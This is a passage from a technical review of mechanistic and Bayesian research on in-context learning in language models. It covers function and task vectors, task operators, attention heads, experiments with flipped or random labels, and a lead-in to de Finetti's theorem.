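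Function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After a prompt of the form "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it.

A vector could achieve this by making a set of plausible answers more likely. The vector for capitals, for example, gives high scores to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". To test this explanation, Todd and colleagues constructed vectors that matched the original's scores for its top 100 tokens. With these vectors, accuracy fell from 48% to 5% for antonyms, but only from 83% to 58% for capitals. Making plausible answers more likely may therefore explain much of the effect on capitals but little of the effect on antonyms.

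Some function vectors can be combined by addition. Suppose the prompt is a list of countries and the task is to name the capital of the last one. Todd and colleagues built a vector for this from three others:

last item's capital = copy last item + first item's capital − copy first item

With this vector, GPT-J was right 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it received ten demonstrations of the combined task. The same method failed for translating the last item into French, where accuracy was 6% with the vector and 45% with demonstrations. Stored operations can therefore combine into new tasks, as the Stanford AI Lab post suggested, but not reliably.

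### What a working vector shows

The English-to-French vector makes a model translate words that were not in the demonstrations. Those translations must come from the weights, so the vector selects a stored ability, which is task retrieval. Function vectors also lose most of their effect when researchers insert them in late layers, which suggests that the translation happens before those layers.

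The same results fit the Bayesian account. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) treats the task vector as standing for the latent task in the posterior predictive. Inserting one vector replaces the average over tasks with a single task. This makes little difference when the demonstrations leave no doubt about the task, as in most of these experiments. Ambiguous prompts would be more informative, because experimenters could check whether the vector represents several tasks in the right proportions, as Yan and colleagues did in small networks.

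*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) defines a task vector as successfully formed when using it brings accuracy close to the few-shot level. A vector can meet this definition even if the model normally solves the task in some other way.

Hendel and colleagues addressed this by leaving the demonstrations of one task in the prompt and inserting the vector for another. With demonstrations of "next letter" and the vector for "to uppercase", the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time. With past-tense demonstrations and the vector for forms ending in "-ing", it followed the vector 95% of the time. The later layers could have attended to the demonstrations but mostly used the hidden state at the arrow. This is good evidence that the arrow matters in simple tasks. The test favoured the vector, though, because inserting it also erased whatever the earlier layers had gathered there about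 the demonstrated task.

Function vectors are further from normal processing than task vectors, since they combine the outputs of heads from several layers and enter the network at a single layer. Neither method explains how the model assembles the vector. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced this in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, on five tasks. They found that the model first represents individual demonstrations in context, then combines them into information about the task.

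### A task that one vector cannot carry

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration, formed as a weighted sum of the original ones. In a linear-attention model, this severely limits what the vector can express. One step of gradient descent on the demonstrations predicts Wx for a new input x, where

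W = Σ yᵢ xᵢᵀ

up to a constant factor. If one combined demonstration replaces the originals, with weights βᵢ, the matrix becomes

W = (Σ βᵢ yᵢ)(Σ βᵢ xᵢ)ᵀ

This matrix has rank one, which means that every prediction is a multiple of the same vector, Σ βᵢ yᵢ.

Such a matrix cannot swap the case of a letter. Let (1, 0) stand for "a" and (0, 1) for "A", with the demonstrations a → A and A → a. Using the two demonstrations separately gives a matrix that swaps "a" and "A" by exchanging the two entries. Adding them with equal weights gives a single demonstration with input (1, 1) and output (1, 1). The prediction is then (1, 1) for either query, which identifies the letter but not its case.

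Dong and colleagues conclude that no choice of weights lets a rank-one matrix map x to y and y back to x unless y = x or y = −x. Both x and y must be multiples of the matrix's single output vector, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix twice must return x, so c² = 1.

They tested the prediction on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations:

| Task | Accuracy with demonstrations | Accuracy with task vector |
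|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Uppercase to lowercase | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Either case to the other | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form, and back | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Copying a letter | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonyms | 0.83 | 0.73 |

In the case-swapping task, the vector usually led the model to output the right letter, but in upper or lower case at random. Copying corresponds to y = x, and producing antonyms corresponds to y = −x if words with opposite meanings have roughly opposite vectors.

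The proof covers the linear model and cannot apply literally to Llama. Multiples of a single vector can produce at most two different top answers, one for positive multiples and one for negative ones, yet the task vector capitalised 91% of the alphabet. The knowledge of capital letters must therefore be in Llama's weights. Another possible reason for the failure on swapping case is that the dummy query influences the vector. A vector extracted after a lowercase letter would then encode "to uppercase" and fail on half of the queries. On either explanation, a model that swaps case from demonstrations must use something beyond a single vector that is the same for every query.

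Dong and colleagues also found that task vectors formed in their linear model without improving its predictions. When training randomly dropped some tokens, the vectors became useful as spare copies of the demonstrations. Inserting a separate vector at every arrow in a few-shot prompt, instead of only at the last, raised Llama-13B's accuracy on two-way tasks from 70.4% to 72.5% with four demonstrations.

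### Task operators

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, proposed a richer replacement for the demonstrations. Suppose an attention head places a share w of its attention on tokens outside the demonstrations. Let u′ be the output it would have if the demonstrations were masked. Its actual output is

u = w u′ + b

where b is the sum of the demonstrations' value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. For example, suppose u′ is (2, 0) and the head places 75% of its attention on demonstrations whose average value is (0, 4). Then w is 0.25, b is (0, 3) and the output is (0.5, 3). Simply adding b to u′ would give (2, 3). The demonstrations thus contribute new information and also weaken what the head would otherwise have produced.

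This identity holds for any softmax attention head, even one with random weights, so it is not evidence about how models learn in context. The empirical claim is that w and b change little between queries within a task. Xiong and colleagues averaged w and b over 32 unlabelled queries, for every head and layer, and applied the averages to prompts without demonstrations. They stored separate values for the fixed words of the prompt template, the query's content and the tokens the model generates.

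The table shows some of their results as percentages of correct answers. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, GPQA contains difficult science questions, and Qwen3-8B is a model from Alibaba.

| Model and task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, translation | 1.6 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 71.9 | 71.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reversing a sequence | 0.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 51.6 | 48.4 |
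| Llama-3.1-8B, removing duplicates | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 28.1 | 37.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 37.9 | 41.3 | 41.7 | 75.8 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, removing duplicates | 0.0 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 21.2 | 22.7 | 19.7 | 33.3 | 34.9 |

The operator's gains are largest where the answer depends on the whole input. Part of its advantage over a task vector may come from size. In Llama-3.1-8B, a task vector has 4,096 numbers, while the operator has about 132,000 for each position it covers. The choice of positions also matters. In Qwen3-4B, limiting the operator to the template words left translation accuracy at 67% but cut accuracy on reversing from 39% to 8%.

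When the operator was limited to the template words, using only the scaling or only the addition reduced translation accuracy to zero. Function vectors, which only add, also scored zero on translation in Qwen3-4B but reached 64% in Llama-3.1-8B. Scaling may therefore matter more in some models than in others.

The results on reasoning problems are harder to interpret. Without demonstrations, Qwen3-8B scored 59% on GSM8K, while the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 75%. The larger model seems unlikely to be worse at school mathematics, so the demonstrations may have helped partly by showing how to set out an answer.

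Averaging over more queries generally moved the operator's accuracy closer to the accuracy with demonstrations, even when that meant a decrease. On the reversing task, the operator's accuracy fell from 56.3% to 51.6%, compared with 48.4% for demonstrations. This suggests that the operator reproduces much of what the demonstrations do, rather than improving performance in some unrelated way.

The operator is relevant to two senses of retrieval. The vector b is what a head looks up in the prompt, and the averaged version cannot adapt to the query. Since it still recovers most of the benefit on many tasks, much of the lookup must be similar for every query. But the information is spread over many layers and positions, which contradicts the idea that one vector at the final arrow carries the whole task.

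### Closer forecasts and smaller subspaces

Accuracy is a crude way to compare task vectors. Suppose a model with demonstrations gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and "negative" 0.1, while the same model with a task vector gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both choose "positive", but the KL divergence of the second distribution from the first is 0.33 bits. Kwon and colleagues propose judging task vectors by this divergence, averaged over queries. They compared four kinds of vector on four classification tasks in two models. Vectors with a lower divergence tended to have higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were stronger than 0.6 in magnitude.

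They then designed a vector to reduce the divergence. They recorded the model's last hidden state for a set of unlabelled queries, with and without demonstrations, and used ridge regression to predict the difference between the two states from the state without demonstrations. The resulting vectors improved average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier methods across eight classification tasks and five models.

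This criterion measures how well a vector imitates few-shot prediction, not its distance from the posterior predictive, so a vector could imitate a non-Bayesian model perfectly. The regression also produces a different vector for each query and adds it after the last layer, too late to trigger any stored procedure. Its success shows that the effect of demonstrations on the final state is fairly predictable, but is weak evidence of how the model produces that effect.

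Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for a small set of directions that carries the task. Their theory concerns linear tasks whose coefficients vary in only r of d dimensions. The Bayesian predictor then needs a posterior over only r numbers, and its predictions don't change when the input changes only in the other directions.

To look for such directions in Llama-3-8B, they used 34 relations between facts, such as country and capital. They took the hidden states at layer 30 and kept the directions that varied most closely with the target answers, which came to 73 of 4,096 dimensions. They then ran each query with 12 consistent demonstrations and again with corrupted ones, and copied part of the hidden state from the first run to the second:

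| Part copied | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 0% |
| All 4,096 dimensions | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| The 73 selected dimensions | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |

Accuracy with consistent demonstrations was 66.0%. In a separate test, Tang and colleagues copied these directions from a prompt showing a different relation. The model's answer followed the new relation 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for random directions and 3.3% for directions estimated from unrelated tasks.

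These effects are strong, but the experiment may not isolate the task. Layer 30 is near the end of this 32-layer model, and the method selects directions related to the answers. In the main test, both runs also had the same query. Copying the directions could therefore have transferred an answer that the first run had already computed, instead of a rule that the second run still had to apply. Tang and colleagues note that copying a subspace can steer a model even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. A stronger test would copy the directions between different queries at an earlier layer, as Hendel and colleagues did with whole hidden states.

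### Induction heads and function-vector heads

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues credited induction heads with most in-context learning, which they measured by how much a model's loss falls over the course of a text. This measure can rise even when the model gets worse. When they disabled other kinds of heads, in-context learning often seemed to increase. Disabling a head can damage ordinary prediction, which leaves more errors for the context to correct, so the loss falls further over the text.

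Literal copying also cannot explain prompts like the one about Marie Curie, and *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) makes the same point about naming capitals.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which Todd and colleagues identified by their effect on the right answer. They disabled each kind and measured the change in few-shot performance, which depended mainly on the function-vector heads. These heads lie slightly deeper than induction heads, and few heads belong to both groups.

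The separation is incomplete because function-vector heads have relatively high induction scores and vice versa, so disabling one group may also remove some of the other's function. The comparison also somewhat favours function-vector heads, because researchers select them for raising the probability of the right answer but select induction heads for their attention pattern. Still, the result counts against prompt lookup by induction heads as the main explanation of few-shot accuracy. It doesn't conflict with the idea that induction heads lower the loss on long texts, which Olsson and colleagues measured.

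### Finding the labels and choosing between them

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), Yang, Cho and Inoue divided attention heads by what they contribute to the answer. They use "task recognition" narrowly, for identifying the set of possible labels. "Task learning" means using the relation between texts and labels to choose the right one.

The model scores each token by comparing the final hidden state with a vector for that token. The vectors for the possible labels span a small subspace. A head's recognition score is the length of its output within that subspace. Its learning score measures how much that part of its output points towards the right label and away from the others, regardless of length.

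Suppose the vectors for "positive" and "negative" are perpendicular and have length 1. A head that contributes (3, 3) along them has a high recognition score, 4.24, but its learning score is zero because it raises both labels equally. A head that contributes (0.5, −0.5) has a recognition score of 0.71, but it has the highest possible learning score, 1.41, if "positive" is the correct label.

Yang and colleagues disabled the top 3% of each kind of attention head in Llama3-8B on seven classification tasks. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were possible labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10%, while accuracy dropped by about 30%. Recognition heads attended more to the labels in the demonstrations, and learning heads attended more to the query.

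This result follows partly from how the heads were selected. Recognition heads are those that write most strongly towards the labels, so removing them should make other answers more likely. Removing the learning heads was more informative, because the model could still give a valid label but was worse at choosing the right one. The term "task learning" may also overstate what these heads do. A head could detect the query's sentiment using only knowledge from training, without inferring a new rule from the demonstrations. However, the learning heads still mattered when arbitrary tokens replaced the usual labels, which suggests that they do more than favour familiar answers.

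Induction heads mostly behaved like recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average within the top 20% for recognition, but only around the top 50% for learning. Prompt lookup may therefore have a role in classification, with induction heads finding the labels that have appeared and other heads helping to choose among them. Yin and Steinhardt found little overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, although each group scored relatively high on the other's measure. Yang and colleagues nevertheless cite that work as showing a strong overlap, which they say their own result echoes.

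The best attention heads for building a task vector depend on the task. In classification, vectors built from recognition heads restored few-shot accuracy, while those from learning heads helped less. Vectors from learning heads worked better when the task was to write a positive or negative film review, which has no fixed set of labels. A task vector that succeeds in classification may therefore encode little more than the list of possible answers.

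### A map that exists only in the prompt

All of these tasks draw on knowledge the model could have stored. In "ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations", Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on a structure that could not have been in its training data. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. The prompt was a random walk in which each word was a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before. The model had to predict a valid next word without being given the grid.

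With enough context, the model gave most of its probability to valid neighbours. Park and colleagues also averaged the model's hidden states for each word and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. As the prompt grew longer, the plot came to resemble the grid. In a similar test with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their usual meanings would suggest, but nearly opposite each other in a later one, matching their positions on the ring.

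To measure the change, they used the Dirichlet energy, which is the sum of the squared distances between the hidden states of neighbouring words:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², over all pairs of neighbours i and j

The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model first infers the structure and then uses it to make predictions.

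They also arranged the days of the week in a new order around a ring. The model still learned to follow the new order, although the usual weekly order remained in the two main directions of the hidden states and the new order appeared in the next two. This separation resembles the one between stored and new tasks in the small networks of Yan and colleagues.

These results count against the claim that models can only recall tasks from their weights, since the connections between the words existed only in the prompt. They do not rule out lookup within the prompt. Park and colleagues considered a simple version of lookup, in which the model succeeds as soon as it has seen a word once or twice, and the accuracy curve predicted by this version did not match Llama's. This is a weak test of copying, because a real induction head might give only modest weight to a single match and more to repeated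 ones.

A 2026 reply, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, makes a stronger case for it. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, copying "bird" after the next "apple" always gives a valid answer. The reply tested this by disabling the two kinds of heads in the induction circuit, the induction heads themselves and the previous-token heads that supply them:

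| Heads disabled in Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | Grid visible in the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | yes |
| 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | yes |
| 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | no |

Disabling 32 random heads left accuracy at about 0.85. Without the induction heads, the grid remained but accuracy was poor, so the grid alone is not enough to solve the task.

The reply suggests that the grid is a side effect of the previous-token heads, which mix each word's hidden state with that of the word before it. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so a word's state, averaged over many occurrences, contains a blend of its neighbours. Suppose that words on a long ring start with perpendicular vectors of length 1, and that the average of its two neighbours' vectors is added to each word's vector. Adjacent words then have a cosine similarity of 2/3, words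 two steps apart have 1/6, and all others have zero. One round of mixing is enough to produce the ring structure, with no need to search for it. The reply found that the same operation on random vectors also recreates the grid.

This explanation is simpler and has better causal support, but it is incomplete. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, whereas the grid becomes clear only after many words. The simulation also adds neighbouring vectors unchanged, while real heads transform them first. The reply covers only the four-by-four grid, where copying is enough. It cites Lepori and colleagues, who found that models represent the layout in such tasks but struggle to use it for other spatial reasoning, and Yona and colleagues, who found that examples in a prompt can override a word's usual meaning and that this affects the model's behaviour.

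## What happens when demonstrations have wrong labels

A simpler test than inventing a new structure is to keep ordinary demonstrations and change only their labels:

```
Review: A joy from start to finish. Sentiment: negative
Review: Dull and far too long. Sentiment: positive
Review: I laughed the whole way through. Sentiment:
```

A model that uses the demonstrations only to recognise the task should still answer "positive", while one that learns the mapping from the pairs should answer "negative". Wrong labels should therefore do little harm under task retrieval but a lot under task learning.

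In some experiments, researchers assign labels at random, which removes most of the information in the pairs. In others, they flip the labels so that the pairs consistently contradict the usual mapping, or they use meaningless labels, such as "foo" and "bar", for which the model has no usual mapping.

### Random labels that did little harm

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. With 16 demonstrations per prompt, replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all models. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

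Other changes to the demonstrations often lowered performance more than wrong labels did. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the models tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points with the usual "direct" method, which picks the most probable label given the text, but by at most 2 points with the "channel" method, which picks the label that makes the text most probable. Giving only the inputs or only the labels worked about as poorly as giving no demonstrations.

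In several cases, models kept most of the benefit of demonstrations even when every label was wrong. In multiple choice, GPT-J kept 97% of its improvement from demonstrations, although its classification score fell by nearly 10%. Min and colleagues took their findings to suggest that language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means capturing the relation between inputs and labels.

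This conclusion was too strong for the evidence. In a task with two labels, a random label is right half the time, so the main comparison was between demonstrations that were all correct and ones that were about half correct. Some models using the direct method also did little better than guessing on many classification datasets, so wrong labels could hardly lower their scores. Individual results also differed widely from the averages, and random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences.

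*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) examined these differences on 17 classification datasets by fitting a line to accuracy against the share of correct labels. In one setup, accuracy fell on average by 0.309 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong. At that rate, making half the labels wrong would lower accuracy by about 15 points. The slope reached 0.815 for hate speech, where GPT-J's accuracy was as much as 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones.

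The reply's results differed from those of Min and colleagues partly because the methods and measures differed. The reply used the direct method and accuracy, while the earlier results it compared against used the channel method and macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight. The channel method made models less sensitive to wrong labels. On most datasets with slopes below 0.1, the models struggled to classify at all, so low sensitivity often indicated failure rather than successful task retrieval.

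The reply also measured how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on correct labels:

label effect = (score with correct labels − score with random labels) ÷ (score with correct labels − score without demonstrations)

Suppose a model scores 80 with correct labels, 70 with random labels and 50 with no demonstrations. The label effect is one third, because randomizing the labels removes 10 of the 30 points that demonstrations add. The labels clearly matter, but most of the improvement remains when they are random.

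### Flipped and meaningless labels

Random labels give a model no consistent new mapping to learn. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023) therefore flipped the labels and used 16 demonstrations per class. They scored answers against the original labels, so accuracy below 50% in a two-label task meant that the model was following the flipped labels.

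The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it gave the flipped answer 77.5% of the time. The original GPT-3 models' accuracy fell only to about 50%, and smaller models mostly kept their usual answers. The accuracy of PaLM, a Google model, fell as low as 31%, but that of its instruction-tuned versions did not fall clearly below chance. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, apparently made the models rely more on the labels' usual meanings.

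The pattern was similar when the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar" replaced the usual ones. Large models lost little accuracy, while small models lost much more. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, PaLM was near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters but well above it with 540 billion. Instruction tuning raised the smallest PaLM model's average accuracy with these labels by 9.6 points. It made models better at learning new labels but less likely to reverse familiar ones.

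*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* used familiar labels assigned at random to measure task recognition and meaningless labels to measure task learning. It compared 14 models from three families on 16 datasets. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of demonstrations increased. Even the smallest version of GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. With numbers as the meaningless labels, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, while large ones improved steadily. With 32 demonstrations, the largest models did better with numbers than with random labels.

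This is good evidence that large models use the pairs, but they may need little new information from them. A model that already distinguishes positive from negative reviews only has to learn which symbol stands for which class, which is one bit of information. With six classes, there are 720 possible assignments, so the model has to learn about 9.5 bits. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* acknowledges that models may map the patterns in demonstrations back to stored concepts, which would be an advanced form of task recognition.

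The two abilities also interact during training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context performance. Combining models with adaptive weights let two small ones outperform a model with more than twice the parameters. (Attention heads also divide along similar lines, as Yang and colleagues found.)

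### How many flipped labels should change the answer?

A predictor that follows Bayes' rule can either ignore wrong labels or follow them. Suppose it gives the usual sentiment mapping a prior of 0.999 and the reverse mapping 0.001, and assumes that 10% of labels are errors. A demonstration with a flipped label then has probability 0.9 under the reverse mapping and 0.1 under the usual one, so each such demonstration multiplies the odds for the reverse mapping by 9.

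After three flipped demonstrations, the odds are 729 to 999 and the usual mapping is still ahead. After four, they are 6,561 to 999, which gives the reverse a posterior of 0.87. The forecast for the flipped label on a new review is

0.9 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.13 = 0.79

Four flipped demonstrations are therefore enough to overturn a prior of almost a thousand to one.

If the predictor instead assumes 40% label noise, each flipped demonstration multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and it takes 18 to reverse the predictor's usual answer. This predictor would keep that answer after the 16 wrong labels used by Min and colleagues, but reverse it after the 32 in Wei and colleagues' two-label tasks. The number of demonstrations could explain part of the difference between their results, but not differences between models given the same prompts.

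Those differences may also have a Bayesian explanation. A model that misreads many reviews gets less evidence from each label. If it classifies only 60% of reviews correctly, a label that contradicts its reading multiplies the odds that the labels are flipped by 1.5, compared with 9 for a model that is right 90% of the time. Larger models could then reverse their answers sooner without having weaker priors.

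With random labels, correct and flipped demonstrations mostly cancel. A predictor that assumes 10% label noise abandons the usual mapping only if flipped demonstrations outnumber correct ones by at least four, which happens in 23% of random prompts with 16 demonstrations. If it assumes 40% noise, 16 demonstrations are too few to make it abandon the mapping. A predictor that is unsure about the noise rate can also infer from mixed labels that they are unreliable, and would then keep the usual answer with less confidence.

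The change is much slower with a different kind of prior. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) models responses to flipped and meaningless labels with Dirichlet distributions, which represent a prior as imaginary counts, like the extra head and tail in the coin example. The table compares these priors with the prior over two mappings and 10% noise.

| Flipped demonstrations | Forecast from two mappings | Forecast from counts of 9 usual and 1 flipped | Forecast from counts of 900 usual and 100 flipped |
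|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

All three predictors start with the same forecast, but the last needs 800 flipped demonstrations to reach 0.5. A model's answers before any demonstrations therefore don't show how much evidence it should take to change them. Label experiments can distinguish recall from learning in a model's behaviour, but a Bayesian predictor with a suitable prior does both. We need the whole curve of forecasts as demonstrations accumulate to tell such predictors apart.

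### What accuracy hides

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured such curves for open models from the LLaMA and Falcon families on nine tasks. Because a transformer makes a prediction at every position, a single run over a prompt gave them its prediction for each label, and so results for every number of demonstrations.

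Random labels lowered the probability of the right answer in almost every case where the model could do the task with correct labels. For the largest LLaMA-2 model, the average log likelihood fell by 0.51 on film reviews and 0.80 on news topics. In natural logarithms, a fall of 0.51 multiplies the typical probability of the right answer by 0.6. Accuracy often changed much less, because the right label can still rank first after its probability falls.

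Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues missed this effect because they measured only accuracy and similar scores, used 16 demonstrations, and included just one model with more than 20 billion parameters. A Bayesian predictor that infers label noise would also show this loss of confidence.

They then tested a mapping that the models could not have learned in training. Two of the researchers supplied private messages, and the models had to identify who wrote each one. All but one of the models did better than guessing. General knowledge of writing style may have helped, but the models had to learn from the prompt which style belonged to which author. This is stronger evidence of task learning than results from replacing "positive" with a new symbol, because the models also had to find what distinguished the classes.

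Models predicted flipped labels more often than chance. Even some smaller models did so, contrary to the claim by Wei and colleagues that small models do not change their predictions. But the predictions levelled off with much more uncertainty than for the usual labels. Arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" were easier to learn than flipped labels but harder than the usual ones. An instruction explaining the flip improved predictions at first but stopped helping as demonstrations accumulated.

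This levelling off counts against the predictor with two mappings and equal noise, whose confidence should eventually be the same for both. A prior that expects reversed labels to be less reliable could produce the gap, as could a large imaginary count. Kossen and colleagues describe the effect of training as permanent, but the models' short context windows limited the number of demonstrations in each prompt, so a curve that looks flat over that range might still rise with more demonstrations.

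### Prompts with many more demonstrations

Longer context windows allowed tests with more demonstrations. As demonstrations were added, the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, on rotated sentiment labels approached its accuracy on the original labels. Rotation assigns each of three labels to a different class, so it contradicts their familiar meanings much as flipping two labels does. The inability to override those meanings was therefore not a general limit of in-context learning.

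Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a Bayesian-style formula to the same kind of change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used up to 128 demonstrations from the financial news dataset. Without any intervention on the hidden states, the log odds for the new mapping over the usual one are

b + γN^(1−α)

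Here b is the log prior odds, N is the number of demonstrations, and γ sets the strength of their evidence. As in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula for training, α discounts evidence as it accumulates, and the model favors the new mapping once the total passes zero.

The earlier example with 10% noise has b = −6.91 and γ = 2.20. With α = 0, which is ordinary Bayesian updating for independent demonstrations, the change comes at the fourth demonstration. With α = 0.5 it comes at the tenth, and with α = 0.7 at the 46th. A small increase in the discount can therefore mean that dozens of demonstrations are needed instead of a few-shot prompt.

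The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's held-out probabilities on rotated labels. The match is close but gives limited direct evidence about demonstrations, because the held-out data came from different strengths of steering, in which Bigelow and colleagues added a direction to the hidden states, rather than from longer prompts. They also fitted averages over 100 prompts, which would rise smoothly even if the probabilities for individual prompts changed abruptly at different points. The discount is an empirical addition, so the fit supports a modified form of Bayesian updating rather than the exact rule.

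### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments still find large differences between models and tasks. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models followed inverted labels on 51.6% of one set of film reviews and 52.6% of another. The paper concludes that they cannot learn the reversed mapping, citing an "override rate" of zero. But it counts an override only when a prediction matches both the true label and the inverted one, which is impossible when the two differ, so the rate would be zero whatever the models predicted. The shares near one half are more informative. They could mean that the models were guessing or that they reversed their answers for only some prompts.

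*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reported better results with small models. It tested transformers, recurrent state-space models such as Mamba, and hybrids of the two. On tasks that depended on the supplied text, all of them improved with flipped demonstrations, including models with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model can learn a flipped mapping. Models with self-attention improved most, but self-attention wasn't necessary.

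Fine-tuning can succeed where prompting struggles. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task of judging whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" reversed. The model did badly with prompting alone and much better with fine-tuning, especially when combined with demonstrations. It could therefore represent the reversed task but had difficulty doing so from the prompt alone.

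In October 2026, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* extended this work to models that process images and text. Using 0 to 32 demonstrations, it tested several recent model families, including Qwen3-VL models with up to 235 billion parameters. The prompts balanced the labels where possible, and in the harder setting also mixed real and counterfactual images, so gains could not come simply from copying the most common answer. As the title indicates, demonstrations can help these models override expectations from training.

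Invented data can also reduce the influence of familiar labels. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, De Wynter (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine formal tasks with up to 100 demonstrations. The tasks included finding a pattern in a string, checking whether one string reverses another and verifying a path through a maze. In seven of the nine, average accuracy was highest with 50 or 100 demonstrations, far more than in a typical few-shot prompt.

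| Task | Best average accuracy across the models |
|---|---|
| Finding a pattern in a string | 94% |
| Deciding whether a binary string has an even number of zeros | 80% |
| Verifying a path through a maze | 63% |
| Checking whether one string reverses another | 61% |
| Calculating a vending machine's final balance | 16% |

All but the last are yes-or-no tasks, so 61% is only modestly above chance. Simple machine-learning methods beat the models' best average on some tasks, reaching 95% on counting zeros and 72% on reversal. However, these methods trained on 2,000 examples, while the language models saw at most 100.

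Replacing the task description with random words greatly reduced accuracy when there were few demonstrations, but accuracy was close to normal when there were many. This suggests that the models could learn much of the task from the demonstrations. However, accuracy fell as test strings became less like the demonstrations, and it fell more than three times as fast with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning as with plain demonstrations.

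When every demonstration given to GPT-4o had a negative label, average accuracy was at least as good as with the normal mixture, which resembles the original finding about random labels. Such prompts show little about what distinguishes the classes, so GPT-4o probably relied on the task description or on stored knowledge. Counting zeros and following mazes are textbook problems, so the model may already know the rule even when the strings are new.

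De Wynter concludes that in-context learning meets a mathematical definition of learning but is not robust. The evidence supports this conclusion for these four models, which date from 2023 and 2024. It doesn't cover reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better on these tasks but to remain sensitive to changes in the test data.

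## Whether predictions stay consistent under reordering and self-generated data

Nobody knows a large language model's prior, so its response to wrong labels rarely rules out Bayesian inference. However, researchers can test the model for two properties that follow from Bayes' rule under any prior. If the demonstrations are independent given the task, a Bayesian predictor treats them as exchangeable, giving them the same joint probability in any order. Its forecast also stays the same on average when it adds data it generated itself to the demonstrations.

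### De Finetti's theorem

Tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are exchangeable because, for each possible bias, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tosses, which is the same in any order.

De Finetti's theorem is the converse. If a predictor's probabilities are exchangeable for sequences of every length, there is exactly one prior π for which

p(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ p(y₁ | θ) × … × p(yₙ | θ) π(dθ)

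Exchangeable prediction is equivalent to Bayesian inference about a parameter θ, with data that are independent given θ, even if the predictor computes no prior or posterior. For a coin, θ is the share of heads in an endless sequence of tosses.

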